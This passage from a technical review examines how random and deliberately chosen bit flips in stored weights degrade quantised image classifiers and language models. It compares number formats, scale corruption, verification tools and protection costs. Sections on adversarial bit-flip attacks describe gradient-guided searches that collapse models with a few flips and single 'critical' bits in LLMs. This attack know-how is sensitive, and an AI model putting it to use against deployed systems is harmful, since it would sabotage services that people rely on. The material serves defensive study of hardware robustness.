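| VGG-11, INT8 | 32 | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG-11, INT4 | 16 | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-50, INT8 | 7 | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
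| ResNet-50, INT4 | 4 | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.2% |

The floating-point ResNets fell close to chance wherever the pulse hit. The clearest comparison is VGG-11, where a pulse in the middle of the 8-bit version left accuracy at 68.1%, compared with 68.2% without errors, while the same pulse destroyed the FP32 version's accuracy.

Most of VGG-11's weights are in one layer that takes up about 98 megabytes at eight bits. Breier and colleagues estimate that a pulse changed only about 0.6% of that layer's weights, and they attribute the 8-bit model's survival to the redundancy of such a large layer. But redundancy cannot be the whole explanation, because the FP32 version has the same layer spread over four times as much memory, so each pulse reached a smaller share of it. Over the whole model, one pulse flipped roughly 0.05% of the bits in FP32 and 0.23% in INT8, yet the INT8 model did far better.

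Integer weights did not help when the pulse hit the first part of a network. Early layers have so few weights that one block covers several layers completely, and everything later depends on them. Four-bit models did worse than 8-bit ones in every position in the table. This would be expected if each block receives a similar number of flips, since a 4-bit block holds twice as many weights and a typical flip changes a weight by more.

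Two features of the experiment limit how far its results generalise. The pulse damaged nearly the same pattern of addresses each time, even on different days, so the 352 corrupted models are closer to one fault pattern applied to 352 stretches of weights than to 352 random samples. Many damaged bytes also became −1 or −2 in two's complement, which is a mild fault for an 8-bit weight. In an earlier pulse experiment that the paper cites, Goswami and colleagues found that small 8-bit models could lose up to 40% of their accuracy.

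### Do quantised models sit in flatter regions of the loss?

Some researchers explain the resilience of quantised models by what the network has learned rather than how its weights are stored. According to Bacellar and colleagues, Baldi and colleagues argue that quantised models converge to "flatter" minima. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly in every direction from it, so small changes to the weights do little harm.

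A standard approximation separates flatness from the storage format. Suppose that every weight receives a small, independent error with mean zero and mean square $s^2$. Close to a minimum, the expected increase in the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}$$

The sum of second derivatives measures how sharply the loss curves upwards, so it is small at a flat minimum. The sum depends on the trained weights and the data, whereas $s^2$ depends on the format and the error rate.

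Post-training quantisation to eight bits barely changes the weights, so the curvature should hardly change either. But for a weight of 0.05 in a group with a maximum of 0.50, the error $s^2$ is about 30 million times as large in FP16 as in an 8-bit code at the same bit error rate. The approximation breaks down for flips that large, but only an extremely large difference in curvature could offset them.

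If we multiply each code in an 8-bit model by Δ and store the result as an FP32 number, the network's weights don't change, so it stays at exactly the same point on the loss surface and the minimum is just as flat. But every weight again has a top exponent bit, and flipping that bit can multiply the weight by 2¹²⁸. Flatness therefore cannot explain the difference in vulnerability between the two copies.

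The experiments support this. Rakin and colleagues (on ImageNet), Breier and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all quantised finished models without retraining, and all found a clear advantage over floating point. GPTQ adjusts weights as it rounds, but only to preserve each layer's output, so there is no obvious reason why it would find a flatter region of the loss.

The explanation is more plausible for quantisation-aware training, which evaluates the loss at weights up to half a step away from the master copy. Training should therefore tend to avoid places where the loss rises steeply within that distance. The argument is weaker at eight bits, because bit flips move weights much further than rounding does. For Gaussian weights with a maximum of four standard deviations, 8-bit rounding typically moves a weight by 0.9% of a standard deviation, whereas a random flip moves it by about 1.6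 standard deviations. A region that is flat over the first distance may not be flat over one 180 times as long. At four bits the ratio is only about 16, so flatness could matter more.

Training with rounding may improve a network. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Rakin and colleagues retrained at eight bits scored 93.6%, compared with 93.1% in floating point, and they suggest that the rounding noise may reduce overfitting. However, this gain in clean accuracy does not show that the network resists bit errors better, because Stutz and colleagues found that networks with nearly the same clean accuracy can react very differently to bit errors.

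Bacellar and colleagues object to the flat-minimum explanation for a different reason: flatness depends on the dataset, so a flat minimum on one dataset does not guarantee resilience on another. This is a good reason to look for properties of the format that hold for any dataset, but it does not show that flatness is irrelevant to a particular trained model. The evidence from post-training quantisation is a stronger objection, because there the advantage appears even though flatness has hardly changed.

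### How much a shorter exponent achieves

If the top exponent bit causes most of the damage, a floating-point format with a shorter exponent should recover much of the integers' advantage. Haripriya and Tudu, in *Fault Robustness of Custom Floating-Point and Integer Formats*, tested this by comparing fourteen formats on three image classifiers and three datasets, with random faults that flip several bits in memory. Their preferred format, E4M11, has a sign bit, four exponent bits and eleven mantissa bits, so it is 16 bits wide, like FP16 and BF16. It needed no retraining, and its clean accuracy was on average only 0.23% below FP32's.

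The table shows the average accuracy loss from worst-case exponent faults and the effect of flipping the top exponent bit in a weight of 0.05. The E4M11 value assumes an exponent bias of 7, which is usual for four exponent bits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Flip multiplies the weight by | 0.05 becomes | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 2¹²⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁷ | 36.2% |
| FP16 | 5 | 2¹⁶ | 3,277 | 34.6% |
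| E4M11 | 4 | 2⁸ | 12.8 | 6.1% |

Moving a single bit from the exponent to the mantissa reduced the loss by more than four-fifths compared with FP16. All three formats have the same number of bits per weight, so this comparison is the same at a fixed error rate as at a fixed number of flips.

Larger flips do not always cause larger accuracy losses. The corrupted weight is about 10³⁴ times as large in BF16 as in FP16, but the loss is almost the same. Presumably a weight in the thousands already does about as much harm as any weight can in these classifiers. A weight of 12.8 is also far too large, but the network can often tolerate it.

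Much of the benefit that people credit to integers therefore comes from limiting how large a corrupted weight can become. Integer codes have the lowest limit, roughly the group maximum. Comparing INT8 with BF16 changes both the number of bits and the range they cover, but the E4M11 result suggests that the range matters more.

Haripriya and Tudu are less enthusiastic about integers. In their results, E4M11 had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 79.5 decibels after rounding. A 16-bit integer format is immune to exponent faults, but its ratio was 10.7 decibels lower than E4M11's, and it saves no memory. INT8 lost more accuracy on the harder tasks, and its ratio was 58.8 decibels lower than E4M11's. That leaves roughly 20.7 decibels, which is poor for eight bits. If they used max-scaling, a ratio that low would imply that the largest weight in a group was about 40 standard deviations from zero,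 so smaller groups might have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

The rounding loss also affects every answer, while a bit error matters only if it happens. Eight-bit rounding lowers a language model's performance so little that protection against random flips comes with almost no loss, but four-bit rounding often lowers scores by a few points. The faults that Sun and colleagues injected reduced performance by 2.3% on average, and only in runs that had a fault. Unless faults are present most of the time, protection against random errors doesn't by itself justify going from eight bits to four.

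## Can a few chosen bit flips still ruin a quantised model?

A few chosen bit flips can still ruin a quantised model. An integer code limits how far one flip can move a weight, but some weights affect the output far more than others. An adversary who knows the model can find these weights, and a dozen flips will then ruin an image classifier, while one can be enough to ruin a language model.

### A few weights carry much of the damage

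Rahaman and Bhunia applied their damage estimate, gradient times flip size, to the sign bit of every weight in nine 8-bit, max-scaled image classifiers. If all weights mattered equally, the most sensitive 1% would carry 1% of the total damage. In the nine networks they carry between 9% and 28%, including the 19.5% already mentioned for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
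|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.5% | 9.1% | 11.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.0% | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| VGG-16 | 28.3% | 18.3% | 26.0% |

In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the next 8% of weights carry most of the rest, and the remaining 91% contribute little.

Max-scaling causes part of this unevenness. Measured by gradients alone, the top 1% of weights in that ResNet-18 hold only 8% to 9% of the total. Their share more than doubles when flip size is included, because a few unusually large weights give a layer a larger Δ, and many of the sensitive weights are in such layers. Using one scale per layer is not the only cause, since *SANAI* (2026), a paper on error-correcting codes for stored weights, uses one scale per output channel and also finds the damage concentrated in the top 1% of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

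Rahaman and Bhunia then let a simulated adversary choose which bits to flip in a network with about 11 million weights. The network's accuracy fell from 95% to 41% after 10 flips, to 11% after 25 and to chance after 50.

Those flips probably compound, because the adversary recomputes the gradients after every flip and picks each new bit to exploit the damage already done. Flipped one at a time, the worst hundred sign bits raised the loss by only 0.031 each. Ten such flips would raise it by about 0.3 if their effects simply added up, which looks too small to explain a 54-point drop in accuracy.

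Protecting the most sensitive weights delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. With an error-correcting code over the top four bits of the most sensitive 1% of weights, the same network scored 93% after 100 chosen flips, 26% after 200 and 10% after 500. The simulation assumes that the code repairs every flip it covers. To avoid any loss of accuracy after 25 flips, the code had to cover 20% of the weights. Sensitivity falls off gradually, so an adversary who cannot alter the most sensitive weights can target others that are nearly as sensitive.

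### Equal amounts of corruption, random and guided

An adversary can use gradients to find which weights are sensitive and which direction to push each one so that the effects add up. Experiments in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) show that both kinds of information help. (This is a different group from the Sun and colleagues who flipped bits in Qwen2.5-7B.) The 2020 experiments added small numbers to floating-point weights instead of flipping bits, so their results concern the sensitivity of networks and not the storage format.

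The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, which scored 72.5% before any corruption. "Unchanged" means within 0.1 points.

| Weights changed | Size of each change | Random | Guided by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0001 | Unchanged | 62.2% |
| All | 0.001 | Unchanged | 22.2% |
| All | 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | Unchanged | 67.5% |
| 100 | 1 | Unchanged | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

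When all the weights change, the random and guided versions move every weight by the same distance and differ only in the signs, so the whole gap between their results comes from the direction of the changes. When only 100 weights change, the guided version also picks the 100 with the largest gradients.

Sun and colleagues prove why random changes do so little. Take a random change of fixed total length, spread over $k$ weights, and let η be its first-order effect on the loss as a fraction of the largest effect that any change of that length could have. The probability density of η is proportional to

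$$(1-x^2)^{(k-3)/2}$$

which concentrates near zero when $k$ is large. The root-mean-square value of η is $1/\sqrt{k}$. A ResNet-34 has about 21.8 million weights, so a random change typically achieves about 1/4,700 of the worst case.

The gap between random and guided corruption varies a lot between networks. In a translation model, 100 guided changes of size 1 reduced the quality score from 35.3 to zero, while random ones barely affected it. But a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 lost no measurable accuracy under the same guided changes, and its accuracy fell from 94.3% to 44.8% only when their size was raised to 10.

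An adversary who flips bits has less freedom than the one in these experiments, because a bit that holds 0 can only become 1. Switching on a sign bit always lowers the weight and switching it off always raises it, so the adversary can use only weights whose sign bit allows a change in the desired direction. With millions of weights to choose from, that is a mild restriction. Bit flips can also produce changes as large as those in the experiments. In an 8-bit group whose maximum is 1, a sign-bit flip moves a weight by about 1, and 100 guided changes of that size destroyed the ImageNet classifier.

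### Thirteen flips among 93 million bits

Rakin and colleagues showed in 2019 that a few chosen bit flips can ruin a quantised network. Their search uses the gradient on a small sample of images to shortlist bits, keeps the flip that raises the loss most, and repeats. It took a median of 13 chosen flips, among 93.5 million bits, to reduce an 8-bit ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy from 69.5% to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered the same network's accuracy by only 0.6 points. The starting accuracy of 69.8% usually given in summaries is the floating-point network's score.

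Larger networks were no safer. ResNet-50, which has more than twice as many weight bits as ResNet-18, failed after 11 flips. AlexNet, an older design with 489 million weight bits, failed after 17.

Rakin and colleagues suggest that an error introduced early in a network grows as later layers multiply it. They tested this on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 by limiting the attack to one layer at a time. Twenty flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, while twenty in the last layer left it at 85%. They caution that this explanation may be too simple for other designs, and in ResNets the chosen flips were spread more evenly across the layers.

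Which weights are sensitive also depends on the adversary's goal. *T-BFA* covers adversaries who try to make a model assign images to a particular wrong class. More than 90% of the flips chosen for this purpose were in the last layer. Protecting that whole layer from flips did not stop the attack, because fewer than 30 additional flips elsewhere were enough.

These counts are upper limits on the number of flips a network can survive, because a better search may find a smaller set that ruins it. On one 8-bit ResNet-20, the 2019 search needed 28 flips to reduce accuracy to chance, while a search that pushed every image towards the same class needed four.

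### Does the bit width change the number of flips?

Rakin and colleagues also attacked their retrained CIFAR-10 networks, which covered four designs at three bit widths each. They ran the search five times on each network, using different sample images each time, and stopped each run when accuracy fell below 11%. The table gives the median number of flips, with the range in brackets.

| Network | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
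|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10 (7–17) | 11 (8–13) | 7 (7–12) |
| ResNet-32 | 12 (8–31) | 12 (9–23) | 14 (10–17) |
| ResNet-44 | 11 (6–22) | 15 (13–17) | 15 (14–50) |
| ResNet-56 | 18 (16–22) | 17 (16–21) | 21 (9–24) |

They saw "no obvious relation" between bit width and the number of flips, and the figures support this. The 4-bit median is higher than the 8-bit median in three networks and lower in the fourth, and the ranges overlap in every row.

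Comparing five runs with five can only reveal a large difference. There are 25 ways to pair an 8-bit run with a 4-bit run, and a standard rank test is significant at the 5% level only if at least 23 of them point the same way. The clearest case, ResNet-44, has 21. The five runs also share one trained network, so they do not measure how much the flip count would vary if the network were retrained. That variation could be considerable, because the 8-bit ResNet-20 in *T-BFA* needed 28 flips under the same search, compared with 7 to 17 here, although the stopping points differ slightly. The data make a several-fold difference between four and eight bits unlikely, but they cannot show whether there is a modest one.

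The flip sizes give no reason to expect bit width to have a large effect either. Flipping the sign bit moves a weight almost as far at eight bits as at four. The low bits make an 8-bit code safer against random flips, but an adversary ignores them.

*T-BFA* extends the comparison down to two bits, using one ResNet-20 for each bit width and a single pair of classes. The figures are the mean number of bit flips.

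| Adversary's goal | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send every image to one class | 6.0 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 37.6 |
| Send one class to another | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| The same, while keeping other classes correct | 4.4 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 19.6 |

Going from eight bits to four reduces the number of flips needed to send every image to one class, but increases it for the other two goals. For the stealthy goal in the last row, the adversary also wants the remaining classes to stay accurate, so the number of flips is not a full measure of success. Accuracy on those classes after the flips was 80% at eight bits, 69% at six, 13% at four and 85% at two. The paper concludes that higher bit widths resist the stealthy attack better, but these results are erratic and come from one pair of classes, so they hardly support any trend.

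The 2-bit result is much clearer, as the attack took roughly four to eight times as many flips as at eight bits. Binary networks behaved similarly. Sending every image to one class took 35.5 flips, compared with 5.2 for an 8-bit network. These networks were trained with very few weight values available, so they learned different weights. A plausible reason for their resistance, as with random flips in binary networks, is that many of their weights have the full magnitude $M$. Clean accuracy also fell, from 92.9% at eight bits to 90.3% at two.

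Low bit widths do worse in an experiment by Rahaman and Bhunia. They stored a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at an average of 3.29 bits per weight, with most weights at three or four bits, and protected the most damaging 1% of weights with an error-correcting code. After 100 chosen flips it scored 14%, while an 8-bit version with the same share of weights protected still scored 95%. Both had gone through training meant to reduce their sensitivity. Rahaman and Bhunia explain that one flip can change almost any 3-bit weight by its full magnitude, so an attacker who can't alter the protected 1% still has many other weights to target. This result is evidence against treating a low bit width as a defence, though it does not directly contradict the 2-bit figures, because the experiment mixes several bit widths in one network and measures what remains after protection.

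### Single flips in language models

Language models have hundreds of times as many weights as these classifiers, and that redundancy might help protect them. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) searched seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights for single flips that push accuracy below chance. They measured accuracy on the MMLU exam and on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. They rejected any flip that would take a weight outside its layer's original range, which excludes the enormous values that flipping a top exponent bit can produce in BF16.

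A single flip was enough to ruin every BF16 model on both tests. In INT8, with only the integer weights open to attack, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the other three took between three and seven flips. Accuracy often fell to zero, which is worse than guessing and presumably means the model no longer gave answers in a recognisable form.

Guo and colleagues also count "critical" bits. They report that Qwen3-4B has 15 on MMLU in BF16 but only 3 in INT8, and they take this as a sign of better robustness. They rank possible flips by gradient times flip size, keep the top 100, and try each one alone on 100 test questions. A bit is critical if flipping it drops accuracy below 25%. They report the best outcome of three runs. Because only the top 100 flips are tested, the count cannot exceed 100 and leaves out any harmful bit ranked lower.

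The count of 3 also includes numbers that the software leaves in 16-bit form, such as biases. The count for integer weights only is 2. The table shows the MMLU counts for all seven models.

| Model | BF16 | INT8, integer weights only | INT8, everything stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 | 2 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 2 | 2 |
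| Gemma3-12B | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 2 | 4 |

The integer weights have fewer critical bits than the BF16 model in every row, and the same holds for all seven models on SST-2. This is decent evidence that eight-bit codes leave fewer single points of failure, even after excluding the flips that are most dangerous in floating point. The advantage is less reliable for the whole stored model. It disappears for three of the seven models on MMLU, and Qwen3-4B has 15 critical bits in both formats on SST-2.

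The exact counts are not very reliable. For an INT8 Llama on MMLU, the paper reports 4 critical bits in one table and 39 in another. The text calls both models Llama 3.1, but the second table is labelled Llama 3. The count therefore varies greatly either between runs or between closely related models.

An adversary who can flip any bit needs only one critical bit, so a model with 2 critical bits is as exposed as one with 50. The count matters more when some bits are out of reach, because a model with fewer critical bits is then more likely to have none that the adversary can use. But putting one part of a model out of reach may not help much. Most of the critical bits that Guo and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B were in a single weight matrix. When they excluded that matrix from the search, they found 18 more, mainly in the corresponding matrix of a neighbouring layer.

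Critical bits are so rare that random errors almost never hit them. Qwen3-4B has roughly 32 billion weight bits in INT8, so a random flip lands on one of the 3 known critical bits about once in 11 billion tries. A model can therefore pass any practical test that uses random flips and still fail after one chosen flip.

Smaller language models are no more resistant to chosen bit flips. Rahaman and Bhunia flipped selected sign bits in three INT8 models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. In each model, perplexity rose from 11–14 to more than a million within 10 flips.

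### Proving that no flip does harm

Zhang and colleagues built a tool, BFAVerifier, that can prove a small max-scaled network has no harmful bit flips, which a failed search for such flips cannot do. The user specifies a set of inputs, such as one image and all slightly altered versions of it, and the class they should receive. The tool then takes each stored parameter in turn, replaces it with intervals that cover every value that bit flips could give it, and calculates bounds on the network's outputs. If the correct class scores highest everywhere within those bounds, that parameter is safe. The bounds are wider than the true range, so the result may be "unknown", and the tool then uses an exact but slower optimisation method.

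For networks that recognise handwritten digits, the fast method proved that about 99% of the sampled 8-bit parameters and 98.6% of the 4-bit ones were safe against one bit flip when the image was fixed. Both figures fell to about 96% when the image could also vary slightly. The remaining parameters may also be safe, but the method did not prove it.

The guarantees cover only the specified inputs, so they do not bound the loss of accuracy over a whole test set. By default, the tool also assumes that the adversary corrupts only one parameter. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and the number of possible attacks grows very quickly with the number of corrupted parameters. The smallest digit network has about 8,300 parameters, which gives roughly 66,000 single flips at eight bits but 2.2 billion ways to flip one bit in each of two parameters. The largest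 network tested had about 6 million parameters, and Zhang and colleagues expect the bounds to be much looser for convolutional networks, the type used in most image classifiers.

They also tested 8-bit networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, checking safety properties that held before any corruption. Between 98.0% and 99.9% of the parameters were safe. Yet in 133 of the 165 tests, the exact method found a parameter whose corruption broke the property. Another 14 tests ended in a proof of safety, 11 by the fast method and 3 by the exact one, and the remaining 18 ran out of time.

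## What happens when the scale or another unquantised number is corrupted?

Flipping one exponent bit in a step size rescales every weight in its group, by a factor of up to 65,536 in FP16 and 2¹²⁸ in FP32 or BF16. The limits on how far a flip can move an integer weight therefore hold only while the step size is intact. Deployed models also keep biases and normalisation weights at high precision, and a flip in one of these usually does far more harm than a flip in an integer code. All these unquantised numbers take up few of the model's bits, so random faults rarely hit them and protecting them adds little overhead.

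### One flip in the step size

The 4-bit step in the four-weight example is Δ = 0.0714, or 1.14 × 2⁻⁴. Its FP16 exponent field holds 11, or 01011 in binary. If a bit of Δ flips, the codes 7, −4, 1 and 0 stay the same, but every weight except the zero changes.

| Flipped bit of Δ | Δ multiplied by | First weight | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | −0.286 | 0.071 | 0 |
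| Exponent bit worth 16 | 65,536 | 32,768 | −18,725 | 4,681 | 0 |
| Exponent bit worth 8 | 1/256 | 0.0020 | −0.0011 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 16 | 8 | −4.57 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Top mantissa bit | 1.44 | 0.72 | −0.41 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sign bit | −1 | −0.50 | 0.286 | −0.071 | 0 |

The exponent rows follow Ko and colleagues' rule for single floating-point numbers, applied here to a whole group. Practically every step size is below 2, so its top exponent bit is 0 and flipping that bit always enlarges the group's weights. With Δ in BF16 or FP32, the flip turns 0.50 into 1.7 × 10³⁸. Breier and colleagues call the spread of such extreme weights "structurally impossible" in INT8 and INT4 because the quantisation scale bounds every weight, but this holds only if the scale itself is not corrupted.

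The harm depends partly on which weights share the scale. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* that rescaling a network's weights usually leaves its decisions unchanged. A moderate increase in the scale of an entire layer may therefore do little, especially if the next step normalises the layer's outputs to a standard size. Changing the scale of one channel or block, however, alters those weights relative to their neighbours. Multiplying the scale by 65,536 is likely to be fatal in either case if the software computes in FP16, because any output that was above 1 overflows to infinity.

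### The error across a layer

Theorem 4 of Bacellar and colleagues describes the error when flips can hit both the codes and the numbers they share. It covers asymmetric quantisation with one scale and one zero-point $z$ per layer. Using primes for corrupted values, a neuron's output is

$$y' = \Delta' \sum_i x_i\,(q_i' - z')$$

and the variance of the sum, before the scale multiplies it, is

$$\sum_i x_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(q_i') + \Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2 \mathrm{Var}(z')$$

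The first term is the scatter from flips in individual codes. The second comes from an error in the zero-point, which shifts every weight in the layer by the same amount, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. If a neuron has 4,096 inputs, all equal to 1, and the zero-point has as many bits as a code, the second term is 4,096 times the first. The corrupted scale then multiplies the whole sum.

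Max-scaling has no zero-point, so the scale $\Delta$ is the only shared source of error. If a bit flip changes $\Delta$ to $r\Delta$ and leaves the codes intact, the output changes from $y$ to $ry$.

Bacellar and colleagues call faults in these shared numbers "rare but potentially catastrophic". They rank quantised weights with a shared scale below pure integers, which have no scale, but above floating-point weights "in expectation", because most random flips hit a code. The ranking is right about how often a catastrophic flip happens. It is not right about the expected squared error, which is the measure their theorems use. Take a small $p$, and a scale in the same format as the floating-point weights. Flips of top exponent bits then add these amounts to the expected squared error:

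$$\text{floating-point weights: } p\,(r-1)^2\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2 \qquad\quad \text{shared scale: } p\,(r-1)^2\Big(\sum_i w_ix_i\Big)^2$$

For inputs that vary independently around zero, corruption causes the same average squared error in a shared scale as in a set of separate floating-point weights. The shared scale fails much less often, but each failure causes a proportionately larger squared error. The practical advantage of quantisation here is that most copies of the model never have such a failure.

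### How often a random flip hits a scale

If $g$ weights of $n$ bits each share a $b$-bit scale, a random bit flip has a $b/(gn+b)$ chance of landing in the scale. With 128 four-bit weights and a 16-bit scale, the chance is 16 in 528, or 3%. With a million 8-bit weights and a 32-bit scale, it is 32 in about 8 million.

Recent hardware formats use even smaller groups. *ReSET* (2026), a paper on running reasoning models with 4-bit numbers, describes two. MXFP4 has an 8-bit scale for every 32 values, and NVFP4 has one for every 16, plus an FP32 scale that applies to all the blocks. Both store values as 4-bit floating-point numbers instead of integers, but a corrupted scale affects them in the same way it affects integers.

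| Storage | Scale's share of the bits | Weights per scale | Scales per million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 32-bit scale per layer of a million | 0.0004% | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 4-bit, 16-bit scale per channel of 4,096 | 0.1% | 4,096 | 244 |
| 4-bit, 16-bit scale per 128 | 3.0% | 128 | 7,813 |
| 4-bit, 16-bit scale per 32 | 11.1% | 32 | 31,250 |
| MXFP4 | 5.9% | 32 | 31,250 |
| NVFP4 (block scales only) | 11.1% | 16 | 62,500 |

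Smaller groups confine a scale fault to fewer weights, but they require more scales, which makes a fault proportionately more likely. In a model with eight billion 4-bit weights and 16-bit scales at $p = 10^{-9}$, the chance that the top exponent bit of at least one scale flips is 0.2% with channels of 4,096 weights, 6% with blocks of 128 and 22% with blocks of 32. An FP16 version of the model would have about eight top exponent bit flips.

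However, smaller groups reduce the harm from ordinary bit flips in the codes, because they lower the group maximum $M$. For Gaussian weights, reducing the group size from 4,096 to 128 weights cuts the squared error from those flips by almost half.

The format of the scales matters as well as their number. An MXFP4 scale consists entirely of exponent bits, and flipping the top one can multiply the block's weights by 2¹²⁸. An NVFP4 block scale has only four exponent bits, which limits the factor to about 2⁸. In tests by Haripriya and Tudu, weights with a four-bit exponent withstood exponent faults much better than FP16 weights, so the shorter exponent should help scales too. A flip in NVFP4's extra FP32 scale can still multiply weights by 2¹²⁸.

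Experiments on block floating point support the concern about shared exponents. This format gives each block of integers one shared exponent, so it resembles max-scaling with a power-of-two step. In *From Characterization to Microarchitecture*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang group that built BFAVerifier) injected faults into a processor design that uses the format. At one fault per ten million bits in the on-chip memories and buffers, flips in the integer part rarely made a model fail, and flips in exponents caused most of the loss in accuracy. Those memories hold intermediate results as well as weights, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of faults in stored parameters.

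### Biases and normalisation weights

Software for quantised image networks commonly stores each bias as a 32-bit integer or in FP32. Quantised language models often keep their normalisation weights, which rescale values between layers, in floating point. In November 2026, Abumandour and colleagues published measurements of the effects of random bit flips in these numbers. They tested six image and audio networks and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, all quantised to 8 bits. Each trial flipped one random bit in either a high-precision tensor or a quantised one.

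In ResNet-18, a flip in a high-precision tensor reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median loss from a flip in a quantised tensor was zero. The network scored 95.9% before the faults, so a typical flip in a high-precision tensor left it at about 21%, compared with 11.2% for guessing. A flip in a high-precision tensor also changed a median of 54% of the network's intermediate values by more than a tenth, while a flip in a quantised tensor changed 1%.

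The other models showed the same pattern. In the six image and audio networks, the squared change in the output scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in the median bias tensor as for one in the median quantised tensor. In the language models, flips in high-precision numbers raised perplexity substantially more than flips in the quantised weights did.

Integer biases have no exponent, so the damage there probably arises because 32 bits are far more than a bias needs. The bias has the same units as the neuron's running sum of integer products, and in ResNet-18's widest layers that sum has 4,608 terms. If weight and input codes are typically about 32 in size, the sum comes to roughly 70,000, or 2¹⁶. About half of the bits in a 32-bit bias represent at least that much, so a random flip has about an even chance of overwhelming the neuron's normal output. The network also adds the corrupted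 bias at every position in every image, whereas an error in a weight has no effect when its input is zero.

Random bit flips seldom hit the unquantised tensors, because the 8-bit tensors hold up to 99.8% of the parameter bits in the image and audio networks. A test that spreads a few flips over the whole model will therefore usually miss the damage that corrupting an unquantised number can cause, and a test that flips only weight codes will always miss it. Guo and colleagues' critical-bit counts rose for most INT8 models once the search included unquantised numbers, which also suggests that these tensors matter.

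### How many weights one flip changes

A bit flip in an ordinary weight changes only that weight, but compression schemes that share information between weights can spread the error. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (Ren, Paria and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of storing a matrix of 16.8 million weights from Llama-3-8B. Three of them are "seed-based", meaning that they store a short starting value for a pseudo-random number generator and a few coefficients, then rebuild each small block of weights from these.

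| Scheme | Fault | Weights changed | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | Mantissa bit of one weight | 1 | +0.01% |
| 4-bit, FP16 scale per 128 | Exponent bit of one scale | 70 | +0.06% |
| SeedLM | One bit of a seed | 8 | 6.90 to 6.91 |
| S-Quant | Simulated loss of block boundaries | 7.31 million | +25% |
| Seed-Q | Simulated loss of block boundaries | 16.77 million | +1,468% |

The 4-bit scale covers 128 weights, but corrupting it changed only 70 of them. The other 58 presumably had the code 0, which gives a weight of zero whatever the scale.

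The small rise in perplexity for the 4-bit version does not show that scale faults are harmless. The test flipped the middle of the five exponent bits, which changed the scale by a factor of 16. Flipping the top bit would have changed it by a factor of 65,536. The BF16 test was also mild because it flipped a mantissa bit, and Ren and colleagues warn that flipping an exponent bit in a single BF16 weight can be destructive.

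The two figures in the millions come from simulated errors, not from flipping a bit in a real compressed file. S-Quant and Seed-Q use blocks of varying length, so a decoder that gets one length wrong may misread everything after it. Ren and colleagues simulated this by replacing later blocks with other blocks from the same matrix. The simulated error began halfway through the matrix for S-Quant and near the start for Seed-Q, which explains much of the difference between their counts.

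Ren and colleagues, who designed Seed-Q, present this wide spread as a security advantage because severe damage is easier to notice. But they did not test a detector, and they acknowledge that the fault disables the model unless there is both a detector and a clean copy to reload.

### What protection costs

Rahaman and Bhunia estimate that an error-correcting code over every weight bit takes 12% to 20% of a model's memory. A code at the same rate would take about 0.4% to 0.6% if it covered only the scales of blocks of 128 4-bit weights. With one FP32 scale per layer, storing three copies of the scale and taking a majority vote adds 64 bits per layer. Protecting the biases also takes little memory. If high-precision tensors hold 0.2% of the bits, two extra copies of them add 0.4%.

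Software could also clear the top exponent bit every time it reads a scale, since that bit should be 0 for any step size below 2. This needs no extra storage. For step sizes between 0.0001 and 2, it would reduce the largest possible enlargement from 65,536 or 2¹²⁸ times to 256 times.

Faults during the calculation need separate protection. The processor design by Zhang and colleagues combines two blocks' exponents with a single addition, so the hardware has time to do the addition twice and compare the results. Their full set of checks, including those on the integer arithmetic, increased the chip's area by 1.3% and its power consumption by 2.81%, and made it 3.55% slower on average.

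Error-correcting memory may not be enough against deliberate faults. Ren and colleagues recommend checking the scales, other metadata and compressed weights against protected hashes or authentication tags before use.

Many published robustness results apply only when the scales are intact. Stutz and colleagues (2020), for example, flip bits only in the integer codes and then multiply by an intact scale. One of their 8-bit CIFAR-10 networks, trained to tolerate bit errors, misclassified only 7.4% of images with 1% of its code bits flipped. The network has 14 layers with weights. If each layer had one FP32 scale in the same unreliable memory, about 4.5 of the 448 scale bits would flip on average. At least one scale would be wrong in 99% of chips, and at least one would have a flipped top exponent bit in 13%. The 7.4% figure therefore applies to a deployed chip only if the designer keeps the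 scales in reliable memory, which is easy because they take up only 448 bits, compared with 44 million for the codes.

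## Which choices in the quantiser change how much bit errors hurt?

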